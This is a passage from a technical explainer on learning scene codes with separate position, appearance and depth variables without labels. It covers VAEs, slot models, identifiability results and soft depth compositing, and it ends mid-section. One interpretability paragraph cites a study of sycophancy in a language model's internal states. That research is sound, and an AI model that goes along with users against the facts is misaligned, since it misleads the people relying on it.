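# Separating position, appearance and depth in scene representations learned without labels, and what this offers interpretability

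## Scenes, latent codes and what it means to separate them

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a code, a short list of numbers that other programs can use in place of the pixels. In most encoders, each number means whatever training happens to make it mean. Some encoders, trained on unlabelled pictures or video, have separate variables for each object's position, appearance and depth (its distance from the camera). Their codes interest researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, because a variable is easier to check when its meaning is known.

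Take a picture of 64 by 64 pixels that shows a red disc partly in front of a blue square. As raw pixels it takes up 12,288 numbers, three colour values at each point. An ordinary encoder might turn it into one mixed vector (the values here are invented):

(0.42, −1.31, 0.08, 2.17, −0.55, 0.93, 1.40, −0.76)

A code with separate variables for each object would look more like this:

- disc: x = 26, y = 30, depth = 0.2, appearance = (1.1, −0.4, 0.7)
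- square: x = 38, y = 34, depth = 0.6, appearance = (−0.9, 0.3, 1.5)

Every entry in either code is a latent, a variable that the model infers from the image without labels. The two codes can hold the same information, and a suitable second network could reconstruct the image from either. But if the disc moves ten pixels to the right, only one number in the second code changes, from 26 to 36, while all eight numbers in the first may change, by amounts that depend on the disc's original position and colour. Swapping the two depths in the second code brings the square to the front. The appearance entries in that code are still hard to interpret, because nothing guarantees that 1.1 means red.

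### Learning a code from pictures alone

The usual way to get a code without labels is to train two networks together. The encoder turns an image into the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training compares the decoder's image with the original, pixel by pixel, and adjusts the weights of both networks to shrink the difference. The code has to be much smaller than the image, because otherwise the networks could just copy the pixels across.

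Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, gave this scheme a probabilistic form, the variational autoencoder (VAE), and many models with separate position and appearance variables build on it. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The code z is then a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. Writing the draw this way keeps the randomness in ε, so the training signal can still reach μ and σ. For each image x, training maximises

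L(x) = E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the image x, and p(x | z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the image given a code z. E is the average over codes drawn from q(z | x). The prior, p(z), is a distribution over codes that the designer usually fixes before training, most often an independent standard normal for each latent. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

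The first term measures reconstruction. If the decoder outputs a mean picture x̂ with Gaussian noise of fixed size s around it, then log p(x | z) equals −‖x − x̂‖² / 2s² plus a constant, so a high value means a small squared error. The second term is a penalty, which for a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal prior is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) per latent. A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the penalty, but if it has those values for every picture, it carries no information about any of them. Moving μ to 2 and narrowing σ to 0.5 raises its penalty to about 2.3. Training therefore favors putting information in a latent only where this improves reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty. L(x) never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability of the picture under the whole model, so it is called the evidence lower bound.

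Neither term of the objective refers to position, colour or objects. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) point out that the objective imposes no structure on the code beyond closeness to the prior. Eslami, Heess and colleagues (2016) had already criticised earlier VAEs in *Attend, Infer, Repeat* for producing impressive samples from codes that "lacked interpretable meaning". They built the structure into the generative model, the part that produces the image, without using labels.

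### Objects, factors, independence and response to edits

Researchers use words like "disentangled" and "object-centric" for at least four different things, and a model can have one of them without the others.

One is splitting a scene into objects, which for the disc and the square means deciding which pixels belong together. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) treats this as a separate problem, called the segregation problem. The best-known method for it is Slot Attention, introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020). Its encoder produces a fixed number of vectors called slots, each of which can describe any object, and its decoder draws every slot separately before combining the results. On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with a few simple solids, the method scored 98.8% on a measure of agreement between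 the predicted and true groupings of pixels. That is a very good score, but it measures only the grouping, and the disc's position, colour and outline can still be mixed together within its slot. Some of this mixing is hard to avoid with the simpler slot decoders. According to *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026), decoders without direct access to the image context force each slot to encode absolute coordinates.

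The right grouping is also less obvious than the example suggests. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a chair, which can be treated as one object, as a back, a seat and legs, or as many small surfaces. Reconstruction error alone does not single out any of these groupings. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) accordingly describes slots as components that may not match physical things.

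Splitting an object's code into factors is a separate task. Dittadi and Winther (2019), in *LAVAE*, gave each object one variable for location and another for appearance, and trained the model on images of coloured squares, ellipses and triangles on a black canvas. Changing one object's location variable moved that object and left the rest of the picture unchanged. The properties within the appearance variable were separated less cleanly. Of six examples in which they varied a single appearance dimension, four changed one property, one changed colour and shape together, and one changed colour and scale.

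Whether two properties are statistically independent depends on the data. If most of the red things in a set of pictures are on the left, colour and horizontal position are correlated, even though a red disc could be on the right. Träuble and colleagues give the example of foot length and body height, which are correlated in any real population but are different properties. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) observes that most unsupervised methods treat disentangling a code and making its components independent as the same goal.

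Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, many of them on data in which they had deliberately correlated a pair of factors. In one dataset they tied the size of an object closely to the viewing angle. Of the 180 models they trained on that dataset at the strongest correlation, even the one with the best disentanglement score had two latents that each mixed size with angle. To explain this, they proved that if the prior treats the latents as independent and the true factors are correlated, a model can reach the best possible likelihood only with an entangled code. If red discs are usually on the left, for example, a cleanly separated code with an independent prior would generate them on the right just as readily, and so give too much probability to pictures that rarely occur. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) offers a definition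 of disentanglement that still applies when factors are correlated. It requires variables to be sufficient and minimal, which roughly means that each should hold everything about its own factor and nothing else.

The fourth notion concerns what happens when a factor changes. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, imagine a grid with one object that can move horizontally or vertically or change hue. They call a code disentangled if it divides into parts so that each kind of change affects only one part. A part may have several dimensions, and for some changes it must. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from turning it in the reverse order, so on this definition no code can separate three-dimensional rotation into three independent angles.

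Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, also characterise factors by how they act on the image, regardless of their distribution in the data (for example, how often red discs appear on the left). Let g be the true process that turns factors s into a picture, and ĝ the learned decoder. The decoder is disentangled if g(s) = ĝ(h(s)) for some map h that sends each factor to its own part of the code. The latent for the disc's horizontal position can then be in pixels, centimetres or some stretched scale, as long as it depends only on that position.

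*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) splits the requirement into two parts. A latent is restrictive if changing it alone changes only its own factor, and consistent if holding it fixed keeps that factor fixed however the other latents change. In a code where x moves the disc correctly but the appearance vector can also shift the disc a few pixels within its patch, x is restrictive but not consistent. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that information about position has got into the variable for appearance.

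The designer of a factorised code reserves its parts for different properties. The code is also disentangled if each part carries one property and changes only that property, which has to be tested. The leaky code is factorised but not disentangled.

### Inspecting, editing and explaining

Someone who wants to understand a model may want to inspect its code, edit it, or use it to explain the model's decisions. Inspecting means reading off a value, such as the disc's position at x = 26. Editing means changing a value and getting the expected change, so that setting x to 36 yields the same picture with the disc ten pixels further right. Explaining means tracing a decision to named values, such as finding that a robot arm reached left because the code had the disc at x = 26.

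A code can succeed at one of these and fail at another. The leaky code allows a clean edit but gives a wrong reading, since editing x shifts the disc by exactly ten pixels, but the disc sits a little to one side of x. Depth can fail in another way. Anciukevičius, Lampert and Henderson (2020) note in *Object-Centric Image Generation with Factored Depths, Locations, and Appearances* that when two objects do not overlap, either drawing order produces the same image. The depth values can then be read, but swapping them does not change the image. Explanation is harder still, because it depends on whatever uses the code. If setting x to 36 redraws the disc in the right place, that shows how the decoder uses x, but a controller trained on the same code might use the appearance vector to determine where to reach.

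The best evidence for these gaps comes from models unrelated to scenes. Researchers commonly inspect an ordinary encoder with a probe, a small predictor trained on the code to see what information it contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives several reasons why an accurate probe may mislead. The probe may pick up something merely correlated with the property, later layers may never use the property, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this with results from a network that solves Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Simple linear probes could read many task variables from the network's internal states, but deleting the directions the probes found hurt performance only weakly, or about as much as deleting random directions.

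*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures the same gap in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study split a probe for true and false statements into features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary). It then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

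Two properties that can be read separately from a model's internal states may still be hard to edit separately. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a language model's internal states for going along with the user and for agreeing on the facts lay in distinct subspaces, but adding a steering vector computed from both could not shift one without the other. The study leaves open whether a finer intervention, such as on single attention heads, would do better. None of these experiments involved a factorised scene code, so they are only a warning about such codes.

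### From Attend, Infer, Repeat to pretrained features

In 2016 Eslami and colleagues gave each object a presence variable, a "what" vector and a three-number "where" for position and scale. Trained on 60,000 pictures with at most two handwritten digits each, their model learned to count and locate the digits. Dittadi and Winther kept the split between location and appearance in 2019, and their model, trained on up to three objects, still counted correctly in pictures with seven. Anciukevičius and colleagues added depth in 2020, so that one object could cover another. Slot attention, introduced the same year, uses a single vector per object with no named parts, and *QASA* (2026) describes it as now a mainstream approach. Daniel and Tamar kept named variables in latent particles, small local codes that they introduced in 2022 and later extended to video prediction. The current version, *Latent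 Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026), gives each particle two numbers for position, two for size, one for drawing order and one for transparency, alongside its appearance features, and trains on real as well as simulated video. Slot models began to work on varied real photographs in 2022, when DINOSAUR, the model in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, reconstructed the features of a frozen pretrained network instead of pixels. The hypothesis was that pixel error mostly rewards getting the colours right. *FORCE* (2026) applies the same method to video, with five slots and no pixel term in its loss.

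The benefit of grouping features into slots is less clear than its popularity suggests. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues gave a language model either seven DINOSAUR slots or the ungrouped features of the pretrained network DINOv2, and fine-tuned it the same way each time. The ungrouped features did better on captioning, scoring 104.1 against 99.3 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions. They also did better on questions about images, with 49.3% correct against 47.5%. Using 35 slots closed about a third of the gap on the questions but none of it on the captions.

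## Why unlabelled images alone do not fix the factors

Suppose every picture shows one disc on a black background, and the disc's position (x, y), measured from the centre, varies between pictures as two independent standard normal variables. A model could use x and y as its two latents. It could equally well use

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2,

which describe the same positions with the axes turned by 45 degrees. The density of two independent standard normals depends only on x² + y², the squared distance from the centre, and turning the axes leaves that distance alone. So u and v are independent standard normals too, and they fit the prior exactly as well. The decoder for the new code turns (u, v) back into (x, y) and then draws what the old decoder drew, so every picture comes out the same. But raising u by 1 now moves the disc 0.7 units to the right and 0.7 units up. Each latent has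 become a diagonal, and nothing in the pictures counts against it.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond normal distributions. For two or more latents z whose density is a product p(z₁)p(z₂)…, as in most VAEs, infinitely many invertible maps f leave the distribution of z unchanged but make each new latent depend on all the old ones (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for every i and j). If the latents are spread uniformly over a square, for example, f can transform each one to a normal distribution, rotate them together, and transform each one back to a uniform distribution. Rotation alone would push the corners outside the square. A decoder that first undoes f produces the same distribution of pictures from the new latents. A method trained only on pictures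 therefore cannot distinguish the two models, and a code that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other.

More data does not help, because the theorem holds even with infinitely many pictures, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out. Statisticians had met the same difficulty before 2018 in independent component analysis (ICA), the recovery of independent sources from their mixtures. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) treats it as well known, from a 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen, that independent latents and a deterministic decoder give no meaningful guarantee by themselves.

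The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary decoders and data. Locatello and colleagues themselves said that real scenes may have structure a model could exploit if its built-in assumptions match that structure. Later theorists have studied which assumptions are enough for identifiability, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine the latents up to harmless changes such as reordering.

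### Twelve thousand models

In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues tested whether the methods then available avoided the problem in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six variants of the VAE, six strengths of each variant's extra penalty and 50 random seeds (starting points for training). When they predicted each model's disentanglement score from its settings, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest, and a good seed often outweighed a poor choice of settings.

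They also found no label-free way to identify the runs that happened to disentangle the factors well. Neither reconstruction error nor the evidence lower bound consistently tracked the disentanglement scores. The best setting on one dataset and measure, when used with a different dataset and measure, did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 54.9% of trials, barely better than chance.

All of these models shared one general-purpose convolutional architecture, with no variable reserved for position, so the numbers do not describe current scene models. They still show that when several solutions satisfy the objective equally well, chance determines which one a model learns.

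### Making position a translation

The diagonal code works only if the decoder can rotate the axes back. Longa and Henriques (2024), in *Unsupervised Object Detection with Theoretical Guarantees*, built an autoencoder whose decoder cannot do this. The encoder is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole picture. It produces one map per object, and the location of the peak in each map becomes that object's (x, y). The decoder draws a small Gaussian blob at those coordinates on an empty map, and a second convolutional network turns the blobs into a picture.

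When an object shifts by ten pixels, its latent also shifts by ten, and when the latent shifts, the drawn object moves with it. In the diagonal code, a disc 30 pixels to the right of the centre would have its blob about 23 pixels away from where the disc belongs. A decoder whose output at each pixel depends on a patch 25 pixels wide reaches only 12 pixels in each direction, so it could not draw the disc from that blob.

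Their theorem rests on three assumptions. The model reconstructs each object in the right place, each object appears in at least two different positions in the dataset, and no picture contains two identical objects. Let e and d be the widths of the encoder's and decoder's receptive fields (the patch of input that can affect one output pixel), and let s be the width of the object. Then each position latent matches a true object position with an error of at most

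Δ = min( e/2 + s/2 − 1, d/2 − s/2 + G ).

G is a normal random variable with the same standard deviation as the blob, because the decoder may respond to any part of the blob.

In the proof, the object appears in more than one place, so the decoder cannot memorise where to draw it and must get the location from the code. The encoder must therefore respond to some part of the object. Any part of the filter may respond to any part of the object, even an edge, so the encoded position can be off by up to e/2 + s/2 − 1, the distance at which filter and object still overlap by one pixel. The decoder may also draw the object some way from the blob, but both must fit inside the decoder's receptive field, which limits this offset to d/2 − s/2 + G. For the object to end up where it started, the two offsets must cancel, so they are equal in size and neither can exceed the smaller limit.

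For a square 9 pixels wide, with e = 9 and d = 25, both terms equal 8 pixels before adding G, so the latent can lie outside the square and still satisfy the theorem. Reducing d to 11 lowers the limit to 1 pixel plus G, so a designer who knows the size of the objects should make the decoder's receptive field only slightly larger than they are. The offset matters less for editing than for inspection. If an object's appearance does not change, the offset is the same everywhere in the image, so adding 10 to x moves the object 10 pixels even when x is several pixels off.

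Longa and Henriques checked the bound on 80 by 80 pictures of a white square, with 20 training runs for each setting. Every error was within the limit, allowing G up to four standard deviations, and some runs hit the encoder's limit exactly, so that part of the bound is tight. They discarded runs that reconstructed less than 99.9% of the picture correctly. This is fair because the theorem assumes correct reconstruction, but it means the results don't show how often training succeeds.

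On rendered scenes with three coloured spheres, 100% of the errors from Longa and Henriques's method fell within two standard deviations of the bound, compared with 78.4% for CutLER, an unsupervised detector, and 43.5% for Segment Anything (SAM), which learned from labelled masks. The comparison favours their method because they kept only runs that had learned all three spheres and computed the bound from the filter sizes of their own networks, which the other two do not share. For a sphere 24 pixels wide and d = 25, the limit is half a pixel plus G, which is strict for any detector. Longa and Henriques acknowledge that CutLER and SAM usually have low errors.

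They also trained on two short real videos. For a car filmed from above, the mean squared error was 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ (in units of the image size), which is a typical error below 1% of the image size. For two balls on a miniature pool table, it was 8.2 × 10⁻³, a typical error of roughly 9%. They call both errors very low, but the error for the pool balls seems too large for that description.

### Decoding each object on its own

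Translation settles the axes for position, but colour and shape have no such geometry to lean on. Here theorists have restricted how the decoder combines objects. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied decoders that draw every object separately and add up the results:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K),

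where z_k is the block of latents for object k.

An example with two balls that move only up and down shows why an additive decoder helps. Let their heights be h₁ and h₂, and let the image be f = f₁(h₁) + f₂(h₂), where each term depends on one ball. Suppose a model instead used the mixtures p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. In an additive decoder, the effect of p on the image cannot depend on q, so the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂p∂q must be zero at every pixel. But this derivative equals ½(f₁″(h₁) − f₂″(h₂)), where each second derivative is an image concentrated around one ball. When the balls are in different places, these two images differ, so the mixed derivative is not zero and an additive decoder cannot produce f from p and q.

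If the decoder had been linear, both second derivatives would have been zero and the mixture would have passed. The theorem therefore requires "sufficient nonlinearity", meaning that the first and second derivatives of the object pictures are linearly independent for every code in the training set. Lachapelle and colleagues confirmed numerically that a simple dataset of moving balls meets this condition.

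If the true and learned decoders are both smooth and additive, and reconstruction is perfect, each learned block depends on exactly one true block. However, the pairing could differ between parts of the dataset. The theorem rules this out by also requiring that the training codes form one connected region and that each object's decoder never produces the same image from two different codes. It does not require the objects to be independent.

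The experiments compared an additive decoder with an ordinary one on 64 by 64 pictures of two balls, with ten runs of each. Both reconstructed the images well. The table shows how closely the learned latents matched the true ones, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Data | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights only | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Heights only, combinations absent from training | 89.5 | 73.7 |
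| Horizontal and vertical positions, independent | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Horizontal and vertical positions, dependent | 99.9 | 78.1 |

In the combinations absent from training, both balls were in the upper half of the picture. The additive decoder could still draw them because the training pictures had included each ball in the upper half separately. But an additive decoder does not by itself ensure that the encoder works on pictures absent from training. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, proved that the whole autoencoder generalizes to new combinations if the decoder has a suitable structure and training also keeps the encoder and decoder consistent with each other.

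*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) places a stricter condition on the decoder, called compositionality, under which each pixel may depend on at most one slot at any given code. It also requires objects to be irreducible, meaning that no object splits into two groups of pixels that share no latent information. A disc is irreducible because the position of its left half fixes the position of its right half. Without irreducibility, one slot could take half of one object and half of another.

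The proof relies on the learned code's limited capacity. Suppose one learned slot affects pixels in two objects. If it encodes all the information about both, too few latents remain for the rest of the scene. If it encodes only part of that information, another slot must encode what is missing and affect the same pixels, which compositionality rules out. This argument works only if the learned code has exactly as many latents as the true one.

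Popular models break that last condition. Brady and colleagues trained Slot Attention and two other object-centric models on pictures of simple shapes, with 16 numbers per slot for objects that had five properties. Slots matched objects better when reconstruction was good and few pixels depended on several slots, as the theorem predicts. But the slots also contained information about other objects, and the decoder presumably ignored that information. A probe on the disc's slot might therefore detect the square, even though the decoder uses that slot to draw only the disc.

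### Sparse effects, changes over time and small codes

Sparsity can replace strict separation when objects share some pixels. Suppose the disc's latent affects 100 pixels and the square's latent another 100, with 40 in common. The table of which latent affects which pixel has 200 nonzero entries. If one latent is replaced by a mixture of the two, tuned so that its effects cancel on every shared pixel, the mixture still affects 120 pixels. The total rises to 220, so a penalty on nonzero entries is lower for the separate code. With 60 pixels in common, the mixture would affect only 80, and the penalty would be lower for the wrong code. Matthes and colleagues prove that, for objects with one latent each, the separate code has fewer nonzero entries as long as the overlap stays below half.

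The exact criterion is intractable to optimise, so training used a substitute that penalises each pixel by how strongly it depends on each pair of slots. On synthetic data with two, three or five slots, this recovered the true slots when the overlap was small. As the overlap grew, more runs ended in bad solutions.

Video offers another solution. In one clip, the disc might move mostly sideways, with variance 4 in x and 1 in y, and in another the variances might be reversed. The covariance of the diagonal latents u and v, which is half of (variance of y − variance of x), would then be −1.5 in the first clip and +1.5 in the second. A training rule that requires independent latents within each clip therefore rules out the diagonal code. Time-contrastive learning, a method from 2016, uses such differences between labelled segments of a recording. It needs more than 2d segments for d Gaussian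 latents (Wu, 2026, *Beyond ICA*).

Wu shows that the labels are not always needed. He replaces the single normal prior with a mixture of several normal clusters and requires that no affine change of coordinates (a linear map plus a shift) maps the mixture onto itself. A single standard normal fails this requirement because every rotation maps it onto itself. With such a mixture, the pictures determine the code up to one affine map, provided the decoder is made of affine pieces and further conditions hold on how pieces and clusters interact. If the latents are also independent within each cluster, then under suitable conditions that map can only reorder, rescale and shift them. The result assumes that the distribution of pictures is known exactly, so it does not establish how many pictures a model would need.

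Translation, addition and sparsity all allow a large appearance vector to carry position as well. The KL penalty of a VAE discourages this, since a second copy of the position would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a small code matters. It trains a general Transformer autoencoder, with no components designed for objects, using the KL penalty and a second penalty that discourages pixels from attending to several slots. The paper's score reaches 100% when every pixel depends on only one slot.

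| Model | Sprites | CLEVR6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no penalties | 57.0% | 54.8% |
| Attention penalty only | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| KL penalty only | 92.8% | 80.3% |
| Both penalties | 95.0% | 83.8% |
| Slot Attention, each slot decoded separately | 91.4% | 95.3% |

The KL penalty accounted for most of the separation between objects on both datasets. On CLEVR6, where objects reflect one another, it did not fully replace a decoder that keeps the slots apart. These scores measure how well the model separates objects from one another, so evidence on whether it separates position from appearance within an object has to come from other experiments.

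### Where real images break the assumptions

If the red disc is partly in front of the blue square, adding the two object pictures turns the overlap magenta. To get the overlap right, the decoder has to remove blue wherever the disc is, so the square's contribution depends on the disc's position and the decoder is no longer additive. Lachapelle and colleagues removed pictures with occlusion from their dataset of freely moving balls for this reason. Most working models use masks to assign pixels to objects, and these decoders are not additive either, because the masks of all objects have to sum to one at each pixel. The theorem therefore covers a simplified version of the models people use. Compositionality is a stricter condition than additivity, so it also fails under occlusion, where pixels along the border between two objects depend on both.

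Shadows and reflections cause the same trouble, because moving one object changes pixels that belong to another. Matthes and colleagues worked out which of these effects each of their criteria allows. Strict separation of pixels rules out shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion. Additivity permits semi-transparent objects if nothing refracts the light and colours mix by exact addition. A weaker condition requires only that the pixels affected by one latent never lie wholly inside those affected by a latent from another object. It allows partial occlusion, shadows and reflections, but fails for an object visible only in a mirror. The 2024 theorem by Brady and colleagues also goes beyond addition by letting the decoder include simple products of latents from different objects. This is still a restricted form of interaction, and their proofs cover products of at most two latents.

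Several of the theorems do not apply when a scene contains identical objects. If two identical discs trade places, the picture does not change, so no encoder can determine from it which latents belong to which disc. If the discs circle each other through half a turn, the final picture equals the first, and the encoder must give both the same code. A code that followed each disc smoothly would have swapped its entries by then, so the encoder's output has to jump at some point during the turn.

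Position and size are also correlated in most photographs. On a flat road, cars farther away appear both higher and smaller. The additive theorem still holds when factors are statistically dependent, but it does not separate variables within a block, and an object's size and height in the image belong to the same block. Matthes and colleagues require that each factor can vary a little by itself around every scene in the data. If height exactly determined size, neither could vary alone, and there would be no basis for calling them two factors. An approaching car also grows in the image, so the change is not only a translation. Longa and Henriques allow for this by taking the worst bound over the range of sizes, which makes the guarantee looser.

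### Factors a person would name

Even when every assumption holds, the recovered factors may not be the ones a person would choose. In Lachapelle and colleagues' example of two balls moving in a plane, their theorem guarantees one block per ball but leaves the axes within each block free, so the diagonal code from the start of this problem can reappear within each block. Participants in one user study had to make sense of sliders of this kind. If a block also holds colour, an invertible map within the block may mix colour with position. In *LINSLOT*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) prove that attributes within a slot are identifiable up to reordering and shifts, but they take the slots as given.

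Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, try to define a factor without reference to people. Two latents count as separate factors if small changes to them alter the picture in orthogonal directions, meaning that multiplying the two patterns of change pixel by pixel and summing the products gives zero. They prove that, under some technical conditions, independent factors of this kind are identifiable if at most one is Gaussian. They present this as a challenge to the impossibility result, but the two are compatible because the impossibility theorem concerns decoders without such restrictions. The rotation example shows why Gaussians are an exception. Moving a round disc along the two diagonals alters the picture in orthogonal directions, just as moving it horizontally and vertically does, so only the distribution of positions can distinguish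 the two pairs.

For factors that may depend on each other, Simon and colleagues require instead that every combination of values can occur. Their example is a ball on a field, whose position can be written as (x, y) or as a distance and an angle. On a rectangular field the requirement favours x and y, since every x can occur with every y. On a circular field measured from its centre, the same reasoning would favour distance and angle, because a large x rules out a large y. The coordinates identified by the theorem would therefore depend on the shape of the field, and may not be the ones a person would use to describe the ball's position.

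## Building a model with separate variables for position, depth and appearance

Objects in real scenes hide one another, which an additive decoder cannot render. Anciukevičius and colleagues (2020) built a decoder that can, by giving each object a depth as well as a position and an appearance code. Later models have replaced several of its parts, but it is still a good model to study from end to end because it is small and current models keep its layout. Majellaro, Collu and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning*, class it as explicit disentanglement, their term for reserving parts of the code in advance.

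### From a scene code to a picture

The model generates a picture of N by N pixels in six steps:

1. Draw a scene code y from a standard normal distribution. It captures how the objects in a scene depend on one another, for example that solid things do not intersect.
2. Draw a background code and decode it into a full-size picture.
3. For each object j, draw a position θⱼ given y. The position is a choice of one pixel for the object's centre, so in a 96 by 96 picture there are 9,216 options.
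4. For each object, draw an appearance code zⱼ and a depth dⱼ, given y and the positions of all the objects.
5. Decode each zⱼ by itself into a small picture xⱼ and an alpha mask αⱼ (a map of how opaque the object is at each pixel), on a canvas of M by M pixels.
6. Put each object in its place, paint the objects over the background from the farthest to the nearest, and add a little Gaussian noise.

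Step 4 deliberately lets position influence appearance, because how an object is likely to look depends on where everything in the scene is. In a perspective view, a cube looks smaller at the back of the scene than at the front, and objects cast shadows and reflections on their neighbours. In step 5, by contrast, the decoder receives only the appearance code and is meant to draw every object in the middle of its canvas.

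Placement in step 6 is a convolution of the canvas with a "one-hot" map, which is 1 at the chosen pixel and 0 everywhere else:

x*ⱼ = xⱼ ∗ one-hot(θⱼ) and α*ⱼ = αⱼ ∗ one-hot(θⱼ)

Suppose the image is a single row of pixels, the canvas is (0.3, 0.9, 0.3), and the map has its 1 in seventh place. The result has 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 in places six to eight and zeros elsewhere. Moving the object ten pixels to the right changes only the position of the 1. Nothing in this step is learned, which rules out the diagonal code.

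Dittadi and Winther had already placed objects this way in 2019, but they added the placed pictures together. That was enough for their handwritten digits, which never overlapped.

### Painting from far to near

The compositor, the fixed program that assembles the picture, starts with the background and adds one object at a time, farthest first. At each pixel it computes

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × x,

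where x and α are the colour and opacity of the object it is adding.

This example uses one greyscale pixel, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white. The background has value 0.2, object A has value 0.9 and alpha 0.8, and object B has value 0.4 and alpha 0.5.

| In front | After the farther object | After the nearer object |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.58 |
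| A | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78 |

If the pixel in the training picture is 0.78, putting A in front gives a smaller error. The model can learn depths from this error, without depth labels. At pixels B does not cover, its alpha is 0 and the value is 0.76 in either order.

The model could also get close to 0.78 with B in front, by cutting the overlap out of B's mask. B would then be a square with a piece missing, and the shape of the missing piece would depend on A's position. Anciukevičius and colleagues give two reasons why their model draws whole objects instead. The small appearance code discourages complicated shapes, such as squares with arbitrary pieces missing, and the compositor handles placement and overlap, so a small code is enough. The layer sizes they list imply 32 appearance numbers per object for their rendered 3D scenes and six for one set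 of flat shapes.

Many models with slots do not produce an object's amodal mask, the full outline including hidden parts. *Compositional Scene Representation Learning via Reconstruction*, a survey by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2022), compares ways of building masks. Slot Attention and several other models apply a softmax across the raw outputs of all slots, so the masks sum to one at every pixel. This is simple and easy to train, but each mask covers only the visible part of an object. A model that decodes each object's complete shape and works out visibility from depth produces the amodal mask directly.

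### Making every step differentiable

Training by gradient descent needs small changes in the latents to make small changes in the picture. Three parts of the design violate this. A mask that is either 0 or 1 at each pixel changes in jumps, and so does a position that selects a single pixel. Sorting by depth also causes jumps. As A comes closer to the camera, the example pixel stays at 0.58 until A passes B and then jumps to 0.78, so the gradient with respect to depth is zero almost everywhere.

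Anciukevičius and colleagues replaced all three with soft versions. The masks take any value between 0 and 1, as in the example. For positions they used a method from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, which turns a random choice among k options into k positive weights that sum to one:

wᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here πᵢ is the probability of option i, and gᵢ is random noise from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution). Choosing the option with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ would give an exact draw from the probabilities. The softmax approximates that draw, more closely at lower temperatures τ. If only two pixels have a significant chance of being chosen, and their values of log πᵢ + gᵢ are 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, and 0.97 and 0.03 at τ = 0.3. Convolution with these weights produces two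 copies of the object, one fainter than the other.

The faint copies help during training. Every pixel has some weight, so the gradient can show whether placing more of the object there would reduce the error, even far from the current estimate. Anciukevičius and colleagues contrast this with Attend, Infer, Repeat, which cuts out and pastes back a movable window and can get stuck when the initial window misses the object.

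Lowering the temperature τ brings the choices closer to exact but makes the gradients noisier. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high τ and lower it to a small value above zero. Dittadi and Winther followed this advice, going from 0.5 to 0.02. The schedule printed for the 2020 model, 0.3 × 2^(0.0001 × epoch), instead rises slightly, from 0.30 to 0.31 over 500 epochs (passes through the data). The model still trained, so lowering the temperature seems not to be essential here.

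The soft ordering comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, a method for rendering 3D meshes. Instead of showing only the nearest surface at a pixel, they mix all of them, with weights proportional to

coverage × exp(nearness / γ).

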